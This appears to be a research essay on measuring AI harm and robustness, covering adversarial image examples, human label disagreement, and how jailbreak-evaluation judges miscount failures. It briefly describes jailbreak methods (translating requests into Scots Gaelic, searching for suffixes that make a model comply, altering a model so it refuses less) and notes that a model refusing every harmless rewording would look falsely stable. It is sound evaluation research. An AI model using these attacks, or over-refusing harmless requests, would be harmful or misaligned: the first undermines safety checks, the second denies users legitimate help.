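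The researchers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large changes. A program altered 100 digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Each pixel could move by up to 40% of the range from black to white, a far larger change than the CIFAR-10 tests allow. Forty people labelled the results, and a change succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%.

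A correct proof guaranteed that one of the models would keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever changes of this size an attacker made. On the program's 100 digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Most people agreed on what the handmade digits showed, so ambiguity isn't the main problem here. The test's label was out of date, and the model had learned to ignore changes that people can see. Robust models ignored such changes more than an ordinary one did. Among the program's successful changes at this size, an ordinary classifier's labels matched people's on 51%, while those of a robust one called Binary-ABS matched on 8%.

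A smaller limit on changes would help, but no simple limit is right for every image. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. By a standard measure of distance, this edit is no larger than random noise that nobody would notice. They prove that building a distance measure that is always consistent with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

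### Images that no longer fit their labels

The CIFAR-10 tests allow much smaller changes, but some of these also spoil the image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many models of different sizes to predict how robust accuracy would grow with more computing power and better data. Their formulas level off at about 90%, even with unlimited amounts of both. Their best model reached 73.71%, still the record on the RobustBench leaderboard. A modified version scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which Bunzel cites as the best result, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% because of a stronger attack. The original model still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

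To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified each image and said how confident they were. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog, and most of the three researchers made the same mistake as the model. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

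Invalid images therefore account for 28% of the model's failures. Without them, its robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The other 1,902 failures were on images that somebody could still recognise, so most of the failures reflect a real weakness in the model.

This correction works in only one direction, because nobody checked the 7,371 altered images on which the model had kept the original label. Some of those might also have turned into pictures of something else, like the digits that Tramèr and colleagues drew, and the model would then have received credit for ignoring the change.

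Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would get 90.46% of the altered images right, close to the level at which their formulas flatten out. The match is suggestive but may be a coincidence. The estimate assumes that people would recognise all 7,371 images that nobody checked, and it relies on the judgments of three people from the research team. The images were also designed to fool one particular model, and attacks on another model would produce different ones. In a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues that the paper cites, altered images fooled people more easily when the attack had targeted a robust network. Invalid images may therefore become more common as models improve, much as the contractors who attacked Ziegler and colleagues' better classifiers tended to produce borderline injuries.

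### What carries over to harm

None of these studies involved judgements of harm. An image classifier must label every picture it receives, but a chatbot can often avoid a contested reply by giving a different one. The judges and filters that label outputs as harmful or safe are more like image classifiers. Whichever label they give a contested output, many people will disagree with it, and training can't change that.

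Contested items also seem to be much more common in harm data. An image's label uncertainty is above 1 if some other label is more popular than the assigned one, and fewer than about 2% of CIFAR-10 images score that high. In DICES, the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations, all of which would score above 1 if the experts' labels were the assigned ones. Ordinary conversations are probably less contested than those in DICES, but a filter that abstained on the most disputed items would still have to abstain on more than 2%.

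Ambiguity in image labels comes mostly from missing information. If a blurry photograph could show either a cat or a dog, a sharper one would usually settle which it is. Some disputes about harm also come from missing information, but when people disagree about values, there may be no fact that makes the assigned label right or wrong.

The label uncertainty score depends on which label is assigned. In DICES, 61 of 104 raters called the reply about the lynching tree unsafe and 35 called it safe. Its score is 0.75 if the assigned label is "unsafe", which makes the item look ambiguous, and 1.25 if the label is "safe", which makes it look mislabelled. Zhang and Evans could take the assigned labels as given because few people dispute what most of the photographs show. For harm, someone has to choose a rule for combining ratings into a label before the score means anything.

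The ceiling calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can write any prompt, because it assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change an input. Without that limit, every prompt is within reach of every failure, so a single failure anywhere would bring the ceiling down to zero.

Without a distance limit, people have to label the attacker's images, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) reduces this work by grouping similar failures and having a person give each group one label. This suits road signs, because everybody reads a 50 km/h sign the same way. With a group of contested jokes, one person's label would decide dozens of disputed cases.

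The finding about handwritten digits probably has a counterpart in chatbots. Developers want a model to keep refusing a harmful request however an attacker rewords it, but some rewordings make the request harmless, as with the mildest PluriHarms question about guns. A model that refused every version would look perfectly stable in a test that only checked whether rewording changed its answer.

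## How does disagreement inflate or hide measured failures?

A measured failure rate can mislead because the judge makes mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb, or because the judge correctly applies a harm criterion that many people reject. Either problem can raise or lower the rate, and readers can't tell from the rate alone which has happened.

### Three raters and one output

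Suppose 20% of people would call an output harmful, and a tester asks three people chosen at random. At least one objects with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. At least two object with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or 10%. All three object with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. The table compares this output with one that 80% of people call harmful.

| An output fails if | Chance of failing if 20% object | Chance of failing if 80% object |
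| --- | --- | --- |
| Any rater objects | 49% | 99% |
| Two of the three object | 10% | 90% |
| All three object | 0.8% | 51% |

Every rater reports an honest opinion, so the variation comes only from the rule and from whom the tester happened to ask. This variation can be large over a whole test. A model that gives 30 outputs of the first kind in 100 requests, and is otherwise harmless, would score about 15%, 3% or 0.2% on average.

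Whether such a score is too high or too low depends on the target. If the target is majority opinion, an output that 20% of people condemn isn't a failure, but a majority vote of three raters wrongly counts it as one 10% of the time. If the target is that nobody should object, the same output is a failure, and a panel of three that counts any objection misses it half the time. With five raters, these error rates would fall to 6% and 33%.

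### How a judge's errors change the score

For tests with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the attack success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - a).$$

Here $a$ is the true rate, the share of outputs that are harmful under the intended criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags. The first term is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms.

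A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03 sounds respectable. It would give these results:

| True rate | Expected measured rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 46.5% |
| 90% | 81.3% |

The same judge overstates the failure rates of safe models and understates those of unsafe ones. When harmful outputs are rare, most recorded failures are false alarms because there are so many safe outputs to misjudge. At a true failure rate of 1%, false alarms make up about three quarters of recorded failures. Progress is also harder to see, since halving a model's true failure rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

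Using the same judge for every model doesn't make a comparison fair, because the judge's error rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. It nevertheless scores the first at 46% and the second at 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| System | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
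| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.76 | 0.16 | 46% |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% |

Most of the judge's errors on the first system are missed harms, while most of its errors on the second are harmless outputs flagged as harmful. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues also collect real examples. One team found that two kinds of judge often mistook the distinctive safe answers of Claude 2.1, an old model, for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The team also found that a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% versus 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it a higher one (64% versus 36%).

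TPR and FPR depend on the criterion for harm. In the test from the beginning, a model gives 4 clearly harmful outputs and 20 obvious jokes in reply to 100 requests. A judge that flags all 24 makes no errors according to the reader who thinks the model should have refused, but has a false positive rate of 21% (20 in 96) according to the reader who finds the jokes harmless. A published error rate for a judge therefore mixes mistakes with disagreement unless everyone shares a criterion.

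### Errors over many tries

A goal usually counts as a success if any try works, so many tries can turn a judge's small error rate into a large one. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its outputs at random. With 100 tries per goal, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, so the harmless model gets a measured failure rate of about 63%.

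This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the judge makes no random errors but always flags one kind of refusal, which the model gives every time for 1% of the goals and never for the rest. With one try per goal, the measured failure rate is 1%, as before. With 100 tries it is still 1%, because the other 99% of goals never produce anything that the judge flags. A tester who tried each goal only once couldn't tell the two judges apart.

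Lasting disagreement between people works like the second judge. Suppose 20% of people object to a certain reply, and the model gives that reply ten times. One rater who reads all ten will object to all of them or none, so the goal has a 20% chance of counting as a failure. If a different person reads each copy, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, although neither the reply nor anyone's opinion has changed. Testers who spread one goal's outputs over many raters and count any flag as a failure can therefore report a much higher failure rate when only a stable minority objects.

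Even when the judge is perfectly consistent, more tries can produce more failures because the model's replies vary. These extra failures come from the model's outputs, and the dispute is about whether those outputs are harmful.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the result of repeated testing depends on whether successes are spread across many requests or concentrated in a few. They sent 100 harmful requests repeatedly to two older Llama 2 models, while varying how random the models' replies were. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost none to a small one, and 49 tries are enough to turn many small chances into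 successes. A judge's false alarms would likewise add little to this share if they fell on the same few requests, and a great deal if they were scattered across many.

### Requests that were never clearly harmful

A test can also inflate the number of failures if some of its "harmful" requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of attacks, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. Without any attack, the models in that comparison "failed" on 31% to 52% of the requests, and in some categories on more than 80%. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it wouldn't violate any sensible reading of the policies.

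They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials targeted at specific groups. Answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. The clear violation would be answering a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to do.

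A model that answered all ten requests would score 100% on the original test. By the auditors' reading, its failure rate would be 10% if the borderline answers are acceptable and 80% if they aren't. The original comparison reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as surprising given OpenAI's explicit ban.

The two harmless requests are plain mistakes in the test. The seven borderline ones are harder to judge because the policy is unclear about them. Several begin with "Can you", which could be a question about what the model is able to do or a request to do it. The policy also prohibited "facilitating" campaigning, and readers could differ on whether general advice does that. Llama 3 answered a request for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents with a template so generic that the auditors doubted whether it was persuasive. Better-written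 requests would settle some of these cases, but somebody at the company would have to decide the rest.

### Counting useless answers as failures

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how misleading it is to count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). They had noticed a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce the result and read the full answers, they found mostly vague or incoherent text that wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

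Five people rated 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 (a completely unsuccessful attack) to 1 (a completely successful one). The answers came from 17 kinds of attack on four models, one of which had no safety training. Souly and colleagues calculated how far, on average, each automated judge scored above or below the median of the five ratings.

| Judge | Average difference from the human median |
| --- | --- |
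| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 |
| Language model asked whether the answer violates guidelines | +0.15 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by a language model | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |

The phrase search was also bad at comparing attacks. Its ranking of the 17 attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it scored highly tended to be ones people considered weak. Souly and colleagues explain this with a second finding, that prompts which get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. A phrase search counts a willing answer as a success even if the answer is useless.

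StrongREJECT, the paper's own judge, gives refusals a score of 0 and any other answer the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness. This scoring is more accurate, but it also reflects a choice about what counts as failure. Someone who thinks a model fails as soon as it agrees to help with a bomb would count some useless answers as failures, and by that standard StrongREJECT hides them. But hardly anyone would object to incoherent text in itself, so much of the +0.48 is probably error. The median also hides disagreement among the five raters, because it stays within the range of three raters' scores whatever the other two give.

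Judges have improved since then. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best judge on a set of 400 answers was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT. JADES still had a false positive rate of 5.8%, so if a model failed 1% of the time, false positives would far outnumber its true failures.

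Some of the apparent error in these figures may be disagreement. Three people labelled each of the 400 answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82), and their majority vote became the reference label. Mu notes that some of the gaps between judges and people may therefore reflect uncertainty in the human labels. The comparison also counted "partially successful" attacks as successes, while a stricter tester could count them as failures. The team that developed JADES also created this dataset, so the two may share assumptions about what a successful attack is. However, JADES also came first on the second dataset, which other researchers had built.

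### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the choice of judge matters by having different judges score the same outputs. They attacked two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. One attack searched for added text that would make the model comply with a request. The other altered the model to make it less likely to refuse. Eight judges from published papers then scored all the outputs.

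The paper's first author labelled the 1,040 outputs from the first attack without seeing the judges' verdicts. The criterion for success depended on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal counted as a success even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the output had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. The author labelled one attack a failure when the model agreed to help make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce.

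The table gives the success rate of the first attack on each model according to each judge. "Missed" means the author called an output a success and the judge didn't, and "added" means the reverse.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Missed | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human author | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
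| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%, although the judges agreed about most outputs. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 outputs and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that the author had labelled successes, so they disagreed about most of the failures that counted toward the score.

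Llama-2 failed more than twice as often as Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as often according to the moderation filter. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Only the filter's result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

Error rates calculated from the paper's counts, using the author's labels as the reference, differed between models for both judges. The moderation filter wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama-2's safe outputs and 7% of Llama-3's. The HarmBench classifier caught 77% of Llama-2's harmful outputs but only 38% of Llama-3's. These differences are a real-data example of the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

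The filter's result comes mostly from error. Of the 34 Llama-3 outputs that it flagged and the author didn't, 32 contained refusal phrases, and most were replies to requests for bombs or other weapons. The filter checks only the reply and seems to react to the mention of a bomb. Without those 32, the success rate measured with it for Llama-3 would fall from 7.7% to 1.5%. A refusal isn't the harm that this test was meant to count, though somebody might find it unhelpful.

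The HarmBench result is harder to categorise. The classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Its criterion is that an output must be an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while the author counted any output that could plausibly cause harm. In a similar case, Llama-3 wrote a fake news story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear. The HarmBench classifier treated it as parody, while Llama Guard 3 and the moderation filter flagged it for violence, and each verdict makes sense under some criterion.

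Changing the cut-off score for harm affected the success rate as much as changing the judge did. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published papers do, gave 1.3% from the same set of scores.

The only human annotator was an author, so we can't tell how often another careful person would have sided with a judge against the author's labels. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. The "missed" and "added" columns therefore contain some disagreement as well as error. A second annotator would have helped most on the 112 split outputs.

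According to all eight judges, the second attack was far more effective than the first, although the measured advantage ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The moderation filter's scores also show that a judge's error rates can change with the attack. The filter caught only 27% of the first attack's successes. At that rate, it could have flagged at most 27% of the second attack's outputs, but it flagged about 66%.

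The literature gives little guidance on which judge to believe. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 didn't define harmfulness, 18 left the definition to the model acting as judge, and only five developed their own.

### Errors that cancel out

A judge can match the human success rate while disagreeing about which outputs are successes. In the table above, the GPT-4o judge with a scale and no criteria found 48 successes, the same number as the author, so both success rates were 4.6%. But the judge missed 16 of the author's successes and added 16 others, a third of its total.

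The second dataset in Mu's comparison shows the same effect. Its 330 answers include no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. Mu's figures for one judge, from the JailbreakBench test, imply that it missed 18 of these and wrongly flagged 30 others, making 48 errors in total. Yet the attack success rate based on its labels would be 26%, close to the 22% based on human labels.

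People's disagreements can cancel out too. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Helpful and Harmless, a well-known dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 for training chatbots. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke a chatbot and then judged which of two possible replies was more harmful. The auditors read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had judged less harmful and sorted them into three groups.

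- Acceptable replies refused for good reasons or explained the problem (11.8%).
- Unhelpful replies were harmless only because the model had failed to understand or answer (44.5%).
- Harmful replies had won because the alternative was worse (43.7%).

To check their own consistency, they labelled 400 conversations a second time. The totals hardly moved:

| Label | First count | Second count |
| --- | --- | --- |
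| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

(The second column adds up to 413, so at least one figure in it must be wrong.) But Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.50, which with totals like these means they differed on roughly 120 of the 400 conversations. Annotators disagreed about whether a lukewarm reply about the Black Lives Matter movement was harmful or acceptable, and whether a confused reply about "the gayest thing" was harmful or merely unhelpful.

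Chehbouni and colleagues take the stable totals as a sign that their categories are reliable. That is reasonable for estimating how much of the dataset is harmful, but less reassuring for someone who needs to know which replies are harmful, for instance to train a judge on them or to fix the model that wrote them. The totals also stay stable only if disagreements in the two directions cancel out. If one annotator had been consistently stricter, the harmful total would have changed.

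Asking workers to compare replies also hid failures. They chose the less harmful of two replies, but both could be unsafe. By the auditors' standards, anyone who treated the preferred replies as examples of safe behaviour would have been wrong roughly 44% of the time. This doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement, because the workers may well have agreed with the auditors that both replies were bad.

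### What happens to disputed answers

When raters disagree about whether an output is harmful, testers can drop it, count it as safe, count it as harmful, or ask someone else to decide. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives enough detail to compare all four options.

Their test covers harms to disabled people. They developed it with disabled contributors because ordinary safety tests look mainly for things like threats and slurs. In one example, a model tells a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Three models each answered 175 prompts, and two of four annotators rated each answer as harmful or safe. The annotators had expertise in areas such as accessibility and attacks on AI systems, and together had experience of several kinds of disability.

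The two annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 answers. A fifth person then ruled 57 of those harmful and 86 safe. Kim and colleagues report the rates that result from dropping the disputed answers and from following the fifth person's rulings. The other two rates can be calculated from their counts.

| Treatment of disputed answers | Harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as safe | 12.8% |
| Drop them | 17.5% |
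| Let a fifth person decide | 23.6% |
| Count them as harmful | 40.0% |

The highest rate is three times the lowest. Some researchers have recommended dropping disputed answers for other tasks. Doing so here hid failures, because the fifth person found harm in 40% of the disputed answers, compared with 17.5% of the undisputed ones. In a test where annotators agree that most outputs are harmful, dropping the disputed ones could instead raise the measured failure rate.

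Asking a fifth person amounts to a majority vote of three in which the same person always casts the deciding vote, so it doesn't necessarily find the correct answer. The adjudicator knew about attacks on AI systems but had no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. An adjudicator with such experience might have produced a rate above 23.6%.

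The ranking of the three models did not change.

| Model | Disputed answers dropped | Fifth person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 16.0% |

Each model's rate rose by about six points, so the order stayed the same even though the rates did not. The ratio between the first and last models fell from about 2.6 to 2. (Kim and colleagues work for Microsoft, which makes Phi-4, but neither the annotators nor the adjudicator knew which model had written an answer.)

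Some of the 143 disputes must be annotators' mistakes, but Kim and colleagues have a reason to think many are not. The annotators all used the same rubric, but they agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (kappa 0.09) and ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). A vague rubric or careless annotators would probably have lowered agreement in every category, whereas disabled people are known to differ about what counts as pity. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the categories are small, kappa is unstable when one label is rare, and no annotator labelled the same answer twice to show how often annotators contradict themselves.

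OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 1% of the answers that the annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate speech classifier flagged 2%. Judged by either tool, the models would have looked almost harmless. The annotators agreed about many of these answers, so disagreement can't be the main reason the tools missed them. Both tools were designed to detect hostile language, which is absent from a harmful but polite answer, such as a suggestion to touch a hot pan.

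### Separating slips from opinions

If testers want to know how much disagreement consists of mistakes, they can ask people the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, built a method on this idea. They assume that each rater has a primary label for an item, meaning the label that the rater would choose most often if asked many times. Sometimes the rater slips and gives the other one. Let $p_{\text{flip}}$ be the chance of a slip and $r$ the share of repeated questions on which raters contradict themselves. With two labels, raters contradict themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, so

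$$r = 2\,p_{\text{flip}}(1 - p_{\text{flip}}), \qquad p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}.$$

If raters contradict themselves 18% of the time, for example, the chance of a slip is 10%. The next step removes the slips from the soft label. If $p$ is the share of raters who called an item harmful, the estimated share who really hold that view is

$$p^* = \frac{p - p_{\text{flip}}}{1 - 2\,p_{\text{flip}}},$$

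or zero if the result would be negative. With a 10% chance of a slip, the correction has these effects:

| Raters who call the item harmful | Estimated share who hold that view |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 37.5% |

Careless mistakes by raters could account for all of a 10% minority, but they explain very little of a 40% minority. The size of the minority is especially useful to know under the any-objection rule, which counts one careless rating the same as one real objection.

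Few datasets contain enough repeated questions to estimate how often each rater slips on each item. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool items with similar levels of disagreement, assuming that raters slip about equally often on them. When a dataset has no repeated questions, they estimate slips from how poorly a rater's labels fit the patterns in everyone's labels. This second method wrongly treats people with unusual but stable opinions as unreliable.

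Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a large set of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Researchers had reported ROC AUC scores of 0.95 on this task. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The usual calculation compares the classifier with the majority label. When they compared it with each person's primary label instead, the best possible score fell to 0.73.

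That figure is for a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict. It would score a perfect 1 on the usual calculation, so the drop comes from people who disagree with the majority even after the correction for slips, rather than from classifier errors. The same correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

The 0.95 therefore correctly measured agreement with the majority, but it was misleading as a measure of how many people would accept the classifier's decisions. The reported accuracy of a judge in an attack test can mislead in the same way. If its makers check the judge only against majority labels, that accuracy doesn't measure how many people reject its verdicts on contested outputs. Gordon and colleagues studied online comments, so the size of the effect could be quite different for chatbots.

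Real toxicity filters have been both stricter and more lenient than people's own judgments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared two filters with the views of its participants. When Perspective, a filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Instagram's filter flagged only 27% of the comments that a majority considered toxic. In the first case, any decision would have gone against half of the participants. In the second, the filter left most of the comments unflagged despite the majority view, which looks more like error or a deliberately high cut-off.

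Asking raters the same question twice can't catch every mistake. A rater who misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them again, and testers will then count the mistake as a real opinion. The DICES raters who marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said would probably have given the same answers in a retest. To find such mistakes, testers have to ask raters for their reasons.

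## Does training on the full spread of labels make models more robust?

Training on everyone's labels, instead of only the majority's, makes classifiers better at predicting which items people will disagree about, and often slightly more accurate. It is much less clear whether it protects them against deliberate attacks. For image classifiers, most of the protection disappears under stronger attacks, and for classifiers that judge harm, nobody seems to have published a test of this.

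### What a soft label rewards

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. If $p_c$ is the target for label $c$ and $q_c$ is the classifier's probability, the loss on one item is

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c.$$

Ordinary training uses hard labels as targets (1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest), while soft-label training uses soft labels.

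Suppose 60% of people call a reply harmful and 40% call it safe, and a classifier assigns probability $q$ to "harmful". The hard-label loss is $-\log q$, and the soft-label loss is $-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$.

| Classifier's probability of "harmful" | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

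The hard-label loss keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so training on it pushes the model toward near-certainty about a reply that divided people. The soft-label loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where its derivative, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero. Its minimum for this reply, about 0.67, is the entropy of the human labels, a measure of how evenly people split.

A filter that blocks everything scored above 0.5 would block a reply that most people condemn, whether the classifier was trained on hard labels (the majority verdict) or soft labels (the share of people who condemn the reply). Soft labels matter when a developer wants a different threshold. An ideal hard-label classifier gives a probability near 0 both to a reply that 40% of people condemn and to one that nobody condemns. An ideal soft-label classifier gives them 0.4 and 0, so the developer could lower the threshold to 0.3 and block the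 first without blocking the second.

Developers can get much the same effect with repeated labelling, which lists an item once for each rater, with that rater's label. If three of five raters called the reply harmful, the training data contains three copies labelled harmful and two labelled safe. The average loss over those five copies equals the soft-label loss.

Both methods need several raters per item. Label smoothing needs only the hard label, because it moves a fixed share $\alpha$ of the target away from the chosen label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels:

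$$p_c = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}\{c = y\} + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y$ is the hard label. With two labels and $\alpha = 0.2$, the target becomes 0.9 and 0.1. It is the same for a reply that everyone condemned as for the one that split people 60 to 40. Smoothing therefore discourages overconfidence in general but carries no information about which items people dispute.

### Photographs, with and without an attacker

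Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on CIFAR-10H, their set of photographs with about 50 votes each, and compared them with the same networks trained on hard labels. Average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set that replaced the usual animals with related ones, such as horses with zebras, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. These gains are small, but all eight networks improved on every test set. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

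In a separate comparison, Peterson and colleagues gave every cat image the same soft label, based on how often people confused cats in general with other animals. This brought the networks' predictions closer to people's, but not as close as giving each image a label based on its own votes.

Part of the accuracy gain could come from correcting wrong labels, since asking 50 people about an image can fix a mistake in its label. Training on the corrected hard label would help too. To separate this effect from that of soft labels, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new judgements for each of a sample of handwritten digits. They trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the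 ordinary digits.

Soft labels still improved accuracy in this comparison. On digits that people disagreed about, a small network, LeNet, scored 69.8% after training on the new majority labels and 74% to 75% after training on soft labels. But Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefits were more consistent results across training runs and better calibration on difficult images. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% chance of being a 3 are 3s. For disputed images, its probability should match the share of people who say the image is a 3. CIFAR-10 has fewer wrong labels to correct, but Peterson and colleagues did not train on the new majority labels, so their study can't rule out corrected labels as the explanation.

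For the attack experiment, Peterson and colleagues first trained the networks on the standard 50,000 training images, then tuned them on either the hard or the soft labels. They used two attacks and reported results for changes of up to 4 in each colour value, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each value in one step, in the direction that should increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, which makes it much stronger.

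| Average over eight networks | Hard labels | Soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy after FGSM | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Loss after FGSM | 5.65 | 2.83 |
| Accuracy after PGD | 0% | 1% |

Under FGSM, accuracy rose for five of the eight networks, by as much as 12 points, and fell slightly for two. The loss fell for all eight. Under PGD, the networks lost nearly all of their accuracy, whichever labels they had learned from.

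Peterson and colleagues argue that soft labels still helped, because the loss rose more slowly during the PGD attack and levelled off sooner. They say this means a successful attack takes much more effort. But the networks still gave the wrong answer on 99% of images. The loss also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answer. A loss of 2.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6% for the correct label, compared with about 0.4% for a loss of 5.65. Guessing evenly among the ten categories would give a probability of 10% and a loss of 2.30, so even the soft-label networks had a higher average loss under the weaker attack than guessing would.

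Peterson and colleagues didn't use any defence designed against attacks, and they note that PGD attacks should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. A fairer test would compare such a defence with and without soft labels.

### Softened labels in adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues used to reach 46% on attacked images. At each step, the developer attacks the training images and trains the network on the altered versions. This often leads to robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked images it hasn't seen. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), one network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images peaked at 48.8% and fell to 43.2% by the end of training.

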